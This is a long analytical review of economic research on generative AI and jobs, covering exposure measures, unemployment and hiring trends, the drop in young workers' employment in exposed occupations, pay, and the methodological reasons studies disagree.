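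Part of the fall in postings may be due to firms' uncertainty about what AI will soon be able to do. Postings dropped further in countries with stricter employment protection, probably because uncertain firms hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss. Klein Teeselink gives a similar explanation for his results on British hiring. Autor and Thompson's data cover nearly four decades, long enough for people to change occupation, whereas ChatGPT appeared only a few years ago.

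De Souza (2026), cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, studied Brazilian software records and found that AI used in production increased the employment of low-skilled and young workers. That is what should happen if the software supplies expertise those workers lacked.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that pay in the United States fell by 4.9% in jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. A drop in demand would usually reduce both pay and employment. The result could mean that demand fell while more people became able to do the work, or that employers reduce pay before they reduce staff. The study's exposure measure doesn't separate expert tasks from simple ones.

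### Tools that help beginners most

The idea that AI lowers the expertise a job needs owes much to studies from 2023. Noy and Zhang took 453 marketers, grant writers and other professionals and gave some of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. Those with access wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 call-centre workers who received suggested replies from AI. The workers resolved 14% more problems an hour, and again the less skilled gained most.

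These results don't show what AI can do now, since the tools are several generations old. They also come from settings where a person still wrote the text or answered the customer. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* points out that AI can have this equalising effect only while workers are still involved. A tool that can bring a beginner close to an expert's standard may also be close to doing the work without the beginner.

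The experiments also don't predict pay or hiring. Tools that narrow skill gaps may help newcomers at the expense of experienced colleagues, and better output in an experiment doesn't show whether employers will hire more beginners.

Newer research partly supports the older pattern. A 2026 randomised experiment by Cruces and colleagues also found larger gains among less skilled participants, but it compared people doing the same task with the same tool. Across occupations, Hosseini and Lichtinger's ratings imply that AI saves more time in expert work.

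People's own knowledge also affects what they get out of AI. Anthropic found in January 2026 that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's request, so someone who can't frame an expert question may get a less expert answer. The call-centre workers didn't have this problem because the software suggested replies for them. In his interview with Singh, Klein Teeselink said his impression was that high earners make the fullest use of AI tools, and noted that many people can't afford a $200-a-month subscription. If his impression is right, a tool that helps beginners most in an experiment could still widen the gap between workers outside it.

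### Degrees and projected growth

The government's employment forecasts for exposed occupations also differ by education. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) summarises a study by Michael Horrigan, who heads the institute, and Erik Vasilauskas. They rated how susceptible 2,087 work activities are to AI and digital automation, then compared occupations' exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034.

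In the most exposed quarter, occupations that typically require at least a bachelor's degree are projected to grow by 7.2% and supply nearly 40% of all job growth. Those that require some college or an associate's degree are projected to shrink by 4.2%, and those that require a high school diploma or less by 3.6%. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), an earlier version of the research that used projections for 2023 to 2033, includes accountants, engineers and information security analysts among the growing occupations, and payroll clerks and customer service representatives among the shrinking ones.

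Horrigan and Vasilauskas suggest that AI may complement professionals and take over more of the routine clerical work. The split in the projections is consistent with that, but only weak evidence for it. According to Anthropic's March 2026 paper, the government's past occupational forecasts predicted little beyond what extending earlier trends in a straight line would have. Clerical work was shrinking long before chatbots, so the projections may mostly extend that decline.

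A degree requirement also shows how much expertise an occupation needs today, but not whether AI will remove that need. The projections also don't cover pay. An exposed profession could grow by 7.2% and still pay less if AI takes over the work that required the degree.

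## Have workers in highly exposed occupations lost jobs or pay?

Economists can already check some older forecasts, though not projections to 2034. For the years since ChatGPT appeared, they also have household surveys, unemployment claims and pay statistics. Up to late 2026, most of this evidence shows no broad job losses among exposed workers. It does show fewer young people in some exposed occupations, and it can't rule out losses too small for the surveys to detect.

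### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the best-known forecast, from 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They judged 70 occupations by hand and used a machine-learning model to extend those judgements to 702. "High risk" meant a probability above 70% that computers could do the job, perhaps within a decade or two. They didn't estimate how many jobs would disappear.

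In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that the method overstated the risk because people with the same job title do different things. A bookkeeper who spends part of the week with clients is harder to replace than one who doesn't. To account for these differences, they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. With the same 70% threshold, they found that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk, about a fifth of the earlier estimate.

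*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the 2013 ratings with what happened between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations compared | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +22% |

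The ratings were partly accurate, since employment grew in the low-risk group and shrank in the other two. Telemarketers, rated at 99%, lost 51% of their jobs, and switchboard operators lost 47%. But the largest gain was also in the high-risk group, where employment of fashion and other models grew by 131%. Employment of technical writers grew by 9% despite a rating of 89%.

Small occupations can shift these averages a lot because each occupation counts equally, however few people work in it. Excluding people who work as models, employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6%, as much as in the moderate group. Chicago Fed slides on the same research include three more low-risk occupations, and that alone cuts the low-risk group's growth from 8% to 1.9%. One of the three, a category of surgical and physician assistants, apparently shrank by 79%, which looks more like a change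 in how statisticians classify the job than a collapse in medical hiring.

Broady and colleagues took their occupations from lists of the 40 where Microsoft's Copilot seemed most applicable and the 40 where it seemed least applicable, so the sample isn't a cross-section of the economy. Employment grew by 4%, from about 8.3 million to 8.6 million, in the 38 high-applicability occupations they could match, and fell by about 1% in the 35 low-applicability ones. The period includes the pandemic and only two years of ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence about chatbots, but it is the opposite of what someone reading the scores as a job-loss forecast would have expected.

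A forecast about offshoring also did badly. In the 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Anthropic notes that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Employers had other reasons to keep much of the work in the US, even though it could be done from another country.

### Unemployment among the most exposed

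Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure draws on records of Claude use. In March 2026, they chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person, they reasoned, wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in job advertisements for one role may coincide with a rise in those for another. Their data came from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households that is used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The survey asks unemployed people about their last job.

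In one study, unemployment rose slightly more after ChatGPT's release among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure than among the 30% whose occupations scored zero, but the difference was too small to distinguish from no change.

This result is reassuring only about effects large enough for the method to detect, which Anthropic puts at about one percentage point or more. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6% would therefore have shown up clearly. So would job losses for the entire most exposed tenth of workers, which would raise the exposed group's unemployment rate to 43% and the national rate from 4% to 13%.

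The finding rules out a catastrophe for exposed workers, but not several hundred thousand additional unemployed. A quarter of the US labour force of about 170 million is a little over 40 million people, so one percentage point of unemployment among them is about 400,000 people.

McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and, according to Lichtenberg, found no sign that unemployment had worsened more among workers in jobs with a large share of tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He also wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. His employer's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that within one to five years AI might do away with half of the office jobs open to beginners and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, just over a year after he said this, but the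 five years don't end until 2030.

The unemployment rate can miss the effect on people who never got a job. A graduate who can't find a first job as an analyst has no previous occupation to report, and may go back to university instead of looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Entry into occupations with zero exposure held steady at about 2% a month, while entry into the most exposed ones dropped by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, the job-finding rate in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022.

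That result was barely statistically significant, and they found no such drop among workers over 25. Some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or found work elsewhere, and surveys record job changes less reliably than employment. McCrory's July update still described hiring of young workers in exposed roles as softer over the past year. Payroll records cover much larger samples of young workers, so they are better suited to detecting this effect.

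### Five scores, and a gap that closed

Exposure scores disagree, so an analyst could find no effect by picking the wrong one. In *AI and Jobs*, published in August 2025 by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their tests with five exposure measures from four research papers. For their main results, they divided workers into fifths using the abilities-based score of Felten, Raj and Seamans.

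Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. The researchers also looked for displaced workers whom the unemployment rate might miss. Exposed workers weren't leaving the labour force more often than before, and they weren't moving to less exposed occupations. Industries that employ many exposed workers continued to grow.

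On two of the five measures, however, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. The difference was about 0.2 percentage points with the ratings GPT-4 made for Eloundou and colleagues, and about 0.3 points with the ratings of Eisfeldt and her co-authors, which also came from a language model. Eckhardt and Goldschlag reasonably treat these differences as very small, but the differences are the same size as the total rise for exposed workers in their headline result.

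More recent data make the headline finding less reassuring. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, extended the main test into 2026. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The institute concludes that the labour market is softening generally and that AI is probably not causing significant job losses. That is a reasonable reading of the two totals, but in early 2025 unemployment had risen by over 0.6 points less among exposed workers, and about a year later nearly all of that difference had gone. If the two calculations are comparable, most of the rise in exposed workers' unemployment came late in the period, when AI agents were spreading.

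Exposed workers start from lower unemployment, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger rise in per cent for them. Suppose the rates in 2022 were 2% for the most exposed and 5% for the least. A rise of one percentage point would then be a 50% increase for the most exposed and a 20% increase for the least.

| | Rate in 2022 | Rise since then | Rate in 2026 | Rise relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
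| Most exposed | 2% | 0.77 points | 2.77% | 39% |
| Least exposed | 5% | 0.85 points | 5.85% | 17% |

Unemployment rose slightly more among the least exposed workers in percentage points, but in relative terms it rose more than twice as much among the most exposed. Percentage points are better for counting how many people are out of work, while the relative rise is a better measure of how the prospects of a typical worker in the occupation have changed.

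### A deterioration that began before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) measured relative risk. They used monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025, by state and by 22 broad occupational groups, to estimate a worker's risk of claiming benefits. Their method was similar to that of the earlier study by Frank, Ahn and Moro. The least exposed group, construction, had an average score of 0.07, and the most exposed, computing and mathematics, had 0.74.

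Exposed workers are normally 20% to 80% less likely to claim than unexposed workers, depending on the quarter. The difference widened during the pandemic because office workers could work from home. It then narrowed sharply, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it was zero.

However, the narrowing began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. After the release, the risk levelled off instead of climbing faster as more people took up AI. The pattern was similar with other exposure scores, including one based on records of Claude use. Earlier AI tools are an unlikely cause. GitHub Copilot became publicly available only in June 2022 and helped programmers, but risk also rose for office staff, engineers and lawyers.

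Frank and colleagues propose higher interest rates as an alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations moved with them. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's launch when the researchers left interest rates out of their model, but once they included rates, that effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation. A researcher who simply compares outcomes before and after the launch can therefore mistake the effects of higher interest rates for those of AI.

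This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the deterioration of 2022, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since. Interest rates stayed high through most of the period in which AI spread, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk for computing workers rose after ChatGPT's launch, so the timing there doesn't rule out AI as a cause. The broad occupational groups also combine customer service representatives with other office staff, so the average could hide a fall confined to one occupation. The records end in October 2025, before most of the agent tools of 2026 reached workplaces.

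### Stable totals, different workers

Unemployment can stay flat while an occupation shrinks, if people retire or move and employers don't replace them. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) therefore also looks at the number of people employed. The first version linked higher exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. The November 2026 revision, which uses a rebuilt score, a new design and data up to June 2026, no longer finds an overall loss of jobs.

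Their new score changes as AI advances. They split each O*NET task into about five smaller pieces and had three language models rate every piece for four stages of the technology: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Average exposure on a 100-point scale rose from about 12 in the first stage to 27, 36 and then 45. The researchers then asked whether occupations whose scores rose more had different results between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. They compared occupations that employ people of similar age, sex, race, education and region.

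One standard deviation of the rise in exposure is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. Occupations whose exposure rose by that much more had 1.9% fewer workers and an unemployment rate 0.16 percentage points higher. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on employment runs from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of about 1%, so the results don't rule out a loss that people in the occupation would notice.

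The results differ widely by age. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% per unit of exposure. Because young people make up about a quarter of workers in these occupations, that fall alone would account for nearly all of the 1.9% overall decline. The decline among young workers was steeper in comparisons ending in 2026 than in those ending in 2025, where it was 3% to 5%. Unemployment didn't rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so the most likely explanation is that fewer young people entered them, not that more were laid off.

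Dominski and colleagues traced the losses mainly to young workers without a college degree in office and customer service jobs, a group most news coverage has not focused on. Programmers and other technical workers, whose exposure rose most, accounted for few of the losses. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in the exposed occupations, though unemployment among graduates rose by about half a percentage point. The workforce in these occupations has become older and better educated, but its total size has hardly changed.

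The researchers checked whether something other than AI could have caused this. They ran the same comparison on 2017 to 2022 and found no such pattern. They also tested remote work, which some economists think has made firms less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for how much remote work had changed in each occupation made almost no difference, but also adjusting for its level removed up to half of the decline. Dominski and colleagues say they don't claim to have measured the causal effect of AI.

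### Men and women

The Pew Research Center found a different split, between men and women, in October 2026. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares employment in 2017–19 with employment between January 2023 and June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. Pew scored occupations' exposure from 0 to about 3.5, and estimated that employment fell by 2.6% in occupations at the bottom of that range and grew by 9.3% in those at the top. Nearly all the difference comes from men, whose change in employment ranged from a 4.9% fall to a 17.8% rise, while the change for women hardly varied with exposure.

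*Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) reports, by education level, the change in employment associated with one more point of exposure.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

The bottom row shows no significant change for either sex, so the gap is among people without a four-year degree. Men and women in this group mostly do different work. The women often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, while the men more often drive trucks or work in construction. The gains in the left-hand column apply to the relatively few men in highly exposed jobs.

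AI may have taken over some of the secretaries' work, but secretarial employment was falling before chatbots, and comparing two periods can't distinguish a new decline from one already under way. Payroll records covering 4.6 million workers also suggest that AI isn't the reason for the gender gap. Fortune (2026) reported in July that job growth for young women in those records lagged behind that for young men by about the same amount at every level of exposure. If AI were causing the lag, it should be larger in more exposed jobs. That finding concerns people at the start of their careers, while Pew's covers all ages, so both may be right. Pew's results and those of Dominski and colleagues agree that clerical and customer-facing workers without degrees have done badly.

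### The economy as a whole

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, measured how far the overall mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the jobs most at risk should have fallen, but they found no such shift. Fortune (2026) quotes a later report from the lab as finding "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, a second-hand account of the lab's findings up to June 2026, reports that turnover between occupations and the length of unemployment among exposed workers were still stable.

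A measure of the whole occupational mix changes little when one occupation loses jobs. If an occupation with 2% of all jobs lost half of them, the mix would change by only about one percentage point, even though the loss would be a disaster for those workers. The measure also wouldn't change if a firm stopped hiring young analysts but kept the same total number of analysts.

The most worrying aggregate figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in "1m+ missing jobs". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report estimates that there would be 1.5 million more white-collar jobs if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. It attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

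The fall of 700,000 was counted directly, while the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. Firms hired a lot of office staff in 2021 and 2022, interest rates then rose, and the technology sector shrank, all of which could have changed the trend without AI. The emphasis on missing hires does fit what Massenkoff and McCrory found for young people and what Dominski and colleagues found for workers under 30. A drop in hiring would also explain why unemployment among exposed workers has stayed low, since the survey can't assign people to an occupation they never entered.

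Job postings give an earlier but noisy signal of hiring. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −29% in September 2026, compared with −40% in July. AI didn't become less capable over the summer, so at least some of the change must have another cause, and a single month's figure is weak evidence.

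### Pay

The evidence on pay is thinner than the evidence on jobs, and it is mixed. Azar and colleagues found that pay fell in highly exposed US jobs relative to less exposed ones. But Frank and colleagues cite a US survey that found small positive effects of generative AI use on wages, and Danish records show no measurable effect on earnings.

In the Chicago Fed comparison, average pay in the occupations where Copilot seemed most applicable rose 21.7%, from $63,363 in 2019 to $77,138 in 2024. US consumer prices rose about 23% over the same years, so real pay in these occupations was roughly flat, although Broady and colleagues describe the increase as sustained wage growth. In the occupations where Copilot seemed least applicable, pay rose 25%, slightly faster than prices. The three economists suggest that labour shortages in manual and service work after the pandemic may explain the difference.

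Pay figures for occupations, including the ones in this comparison, often come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which is poorly suited to year-to-year comparisons, as the agency itself cautions. To get enough responses for hundreds of occupations, the agency pools six rounds of the survey over three years. The May 2024 figures include rounds from as early as November 2021, and three of the six took place before ChatGPT was released. The agency adjusts older pay data to bring them up to date, but an abrupt change in one occupation's pay would still take years to show fully. Changes in job classifications or the agency's methods can also cause jumps in the figures.

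Average pay can also rise because lower-paid workers have left. If an occupation has four juniors on $20 an hour and six seniors on $40, the average is $32. If two juniors leave and the employer doesn't replace them, the average rises 9% to $35, although nobody has had a raise. The makeup of exposed occupations has in fact changed, as Dominski and colleagues found that their workforce had become older and more educated. Unless a study follows the same people or adjusts for changes in who works there, rising pay in an exposed occupation doesn't rule out a loss of entry-level jobs.

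There is some evidence on how individual graduates fared. Frank and colleagues used university syllabuses to measure how much of what students had learned overlapped with what language models can do. After ChatGPT, graduates with more of this content in their courses found a first job faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations started on higher pay. One would expect the opposite if AI had made their knowledge worthless. However, the salaries are Revelio Labs estimates based on job title, employer and location, and the researchers couldn't check them against actual pay. The study also leaves out graduates who found no job within three years.

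### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group of researchers set up the comparison.

| Research | Data and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CPS, before and after ChatGPT | Top quarter by observed exposure against zero exposure | No clear change in the unemployment gap |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | CPS, 2022 to early 2025 | Most against least exposed fifth | Unemployment up 0.30 against 0.94 points |
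| SIEPR | CPS, 2022 to 2026 | Most against least exposed fifth | Unemployment up 0.77 against 0.85 points |
| Frank and colleagues | Benefit claims, 2015 to October 2025 | 22 occupational groups by exposure | Relative risk up from early 2022, then level |
| Dominski and colleagues | CPS, early 2023 to early 2026 | Larger against smaller rises in exposure | No clear overall change; under-30s down 8% |
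| Smith | CPS, 2017–19 against 2023 to mid-2026 | Occupations by exposure score | More growth with exposure for men, not for women |
| Broady and colleagues | Employer survey, 2019 to 2024 | Copilot most against least applicable | Employment up 4% against down 1% |

Five of the seven studies use the same survey, the Current Population Survey, so an error or chance movement in it would affect all five. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five studies with independent data.

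Eckhardt and Goldschlag found broadly similar unemployment trends with all five of their exposure scores. The choice of score matters more when the expected effect is small, because a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points appeared with only two of the five. Dominski and colleagues also use the change in a score instead of its level, because they think the level mostly reflects lasting features of desk work, which affect employment whether or not AI improves.

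The answer depends heavily on which outcome is measured. If firms stop recruiting juniors, young workers' employment should fall first, total employment should fall slightly, and unemployment by last occupation should stay the same. The studies have found roughly this pattern. An economist who looks only at unemployment and one who looks only at young workers' employment can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same firms.

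So does the start date. The Chicago Fed figures for the 38 occupations where Copilot seemed most applicable show by how much.

| Starting year | Change in employment to 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | +4% |
| 2020 | +9% |
| 2023 | −0.5% |

Office employment rose strongly after 2019, peaked around April 2023 and then declined. A count that starts in 2020 therefore includes the recovery from the pandemic, while one that starts in 2023 begins at the peak. This difference explains why Pew reports growth in exposed occupations while the Burning Glass Institute reports a fall in white-collar work. Pew compares the average of the later years with the years before the pandemic, so the earlier gains outweigh the later losses.

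Choosing a comparison group is the hardest part. Exposed workers have more education and higher pay than unexposed ones, and they mostly work indoors at desks. If high interest rates stop a housing project, bricklayers lose their jobs, and software developers seem to have done well by comparison even if some of them have lost work because of AI. Dominski and colleagues partly address this by comparing occupations that employ similar people, but similar people can still work in industries that are doing very differently.

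AI could also harm the comparison group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, which frees that worker to do the job of one of the less skilled workers, whom the firm then lays off. AI caused this job loss, but the laid-off worker's occupation has a low score, so in a comparison of exposed and unexposed workers it would count as evidence that exposure protects people.

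## Is AI reducing the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations?

In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in exposed occupations, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them, while it has grown in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of payroll records by three Stanford economists. The November 2025 version reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. In the revised study, the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs is wider, but the estimate behind the 16% is weaker.

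### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP payroll records that between late 2022 and September 2025, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds and rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. ADP runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The researchers followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, so that growth in ADP's client list wouldn't look like growth in jobs. They ranked occupations by the GPT-4 exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues and checked the results against records of Claude use.

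A struggling company could produce this pattern without AI. If a software firm loses customers and stops recruiting, young people in exposed jobs suffer most because those are the people it usually recruits. The economists therefore compared jobs within the same firm. For each age group they estimated

log(expected employment) = firm-and-fifth effect + firm-and-month effect + fifth-and-month effect.

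The firm-and-fifth effect accounts for lasting differences in size between a firm's exposure groups, such as a bank always having more analysts than cleaners. The firm-and-month effect accounts for anything that changes employment across all of a firm's jobs in the same proportion, such as a lost contract. The last term gives the result, which is the change in employment in an exposure group compared with the least exposed group at the same firms.

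Suppose a firm's young staff fall from 50 to 35 in highly exposed jobs and from 20 to 18 in the least exposed ones. The firm-and-month effect accounts for the 10% fall that both groups share. The highly exposed jobs then show a relative fall of about 22%, since 0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.78. The method can't remove a shock that hits only some of a firm's jobs, such as moving its programming abroad.

The November estimate was a fall of 15 log points. A log point is close to 1% for small changes, but by the usual conversion a fall of 15 of them is about 14%, so the published 16% looks slightly high.

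### Why the fall appears only where AI automates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's labels for conversations to calculate what share of Claude use for each occupation's tasks was automation and what share was augmentation. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automation, but not in those with the most augmentation.

The August 2026 version of the study tests the automation and augmentation shares together, along with total Claude use. An increase of one standard deviation in the automation share was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4% lower among those aged 26 to 30, and under 1% lower among workers over 40. Augmentation had no clear link with employment among young people and a small positive link, about 2%, among workers aged 41 to 49.

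The economists think a firm needs fewer beginners when AI completes whole tasks, but still needs a person where AI only assists. The age pattern is their best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason higher interest rates would harm young people only in jobs where AI is used to automate tasks. But the Claude records date from 2025 and later, after the decline had begun. If a firm stopped hiring juniors for some other reason, its remaining staff might give the juniors' work to Claude, which would produce the same correlation.

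### A wider gap and a weaker estimate

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data through June 2026, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

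The 19% is a gap between the exposed group and the comparison group, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Someone who becomes a care assistant instead of a programmer counts twice, as one fewer worker in the exposed group and one more in the comparison group. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

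The within-firm estimate has shrunk. After the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing codes, the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth was about 7 log points. Under the stricter rules for including firms that they used in August 2025, the estimate went from about 12 log points to about 5, which they can't distinguish from zero. The estimated fall in the second most exposed fifth has held up better, at 11 to 13 log points.

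*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of the revision, accepts that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. The 16% figure is out of date, and differences between firms probably explain a good deal of the much larger raw gap.

### Interest rates, the technology slump and tax

When ChatGPT appeared, interest rates were already rising and a hiring boom at technology firms was ending. A change in tax law also stopped firms from immediately deducting research costs, including the cost of developing software. Each of these changes could have reduced the hiring of young programmers.

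The revised study tests these explanations by adjusting for them or by leaving out the jobs they affect most. The figures below compare employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Firms followed since 2018, no adjustment** | −17.9 |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
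| Adjusted for remote work | −15.2 |
| Adjusted for share of graduates | −9.1 |
| Adjusted for all three | −8.0 (not significant) |
| **Firms followed since 2021, no adjustment** | −19.3 |
| Without computer occupations | −19.0 |
| Without technology firms | −16.6 |

The technology slump and the tax change can't explain much, because the gap is almost as large when either programmers or technology firms are excluded. The evidence against interest rates as the explanation is good but less conclusive. Occupations that are sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects goods industries, and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked, which interest rates don't easily explain.

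Education is the most serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the gap. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the adjustment reduces the gap to 6 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would reduce hiring in graduate jobs even without AI. But AI may also substitute for formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The economists reasonably treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, although the lower end is weak evidence of any effect.

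### Declines that began too early

The main critique is *Looking for the Ladder*, by Google economists Iscenko and Millet (2026). *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises their central finding that job advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before ChatGPT's release, and if AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

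They also argue that a general hiring slowdown can look like a loss of junior jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, all hired at 22, with 25 at each age. Every year 25 of them turn 26, so the firm must hire 25 people to keep the group at 100. If it halves its hiring for some reason other than replacing juniors with AI, the group drops to about 88 within a year. The number of older workers holds up because 25 people still move into that group.

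This effect should be strongest in graduate occupations, where people start at 22 or later, while many people in other jobs start earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the effect should be weaker.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note from February 2026, concedes more about timing. It reports that the fall becomes significant only in 2024 after controlling for firm-level shocks, and that earlier declines are probably at least partly due to other factors. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says the researchers attribute those earlier declines to macroeconomic factors rather than AI, which is a little stronger than what they wrote. The concession arguably makes AI a more believable explanation, because few firms could have reorganised their work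 around chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

The November version said that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before chatbots, but the August revision reports that exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. That loss erased the pandemic gain and left exposed occupations about 17 points below their earlier relative position. Frank and colleagues' finding that exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT is consistent with the reversal of the pandemic gain, but not obviously with the further 17-point fall.

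### Other records and other countries

The ADP sample over-represents large firms, so young people may have found similar work at smaller ones. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The gaps in the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but differ for education, health and public administration. A change in how the government weights its survey explains part of the difference.

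*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US government records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, adjusted employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, and also finds some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic. The government records identify workers' industries but not their occupations, though they aren't limited to employers that use the payroll company ADP.

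Evidence from other countries shows a similar pattern, but it gives less support to the claim that AI is the cause. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues found a 5.5% relative fall for 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs at the same employers, close to the revised American within-firm estimate. SIEPR reports similar effects on hiring in Britain, beginning in 2022.

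Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI causes the pattern, one would expect it to be stronger at firms that promote AI. Employees may use AI without encouragement, and firms may cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but the result still counts against the simplest version of the theory that AI is responsible.

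### Firms that recruit people to install AI

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a more direct test than using an exposure score. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using online CVs and job advertisements covering 281,111 US firms.

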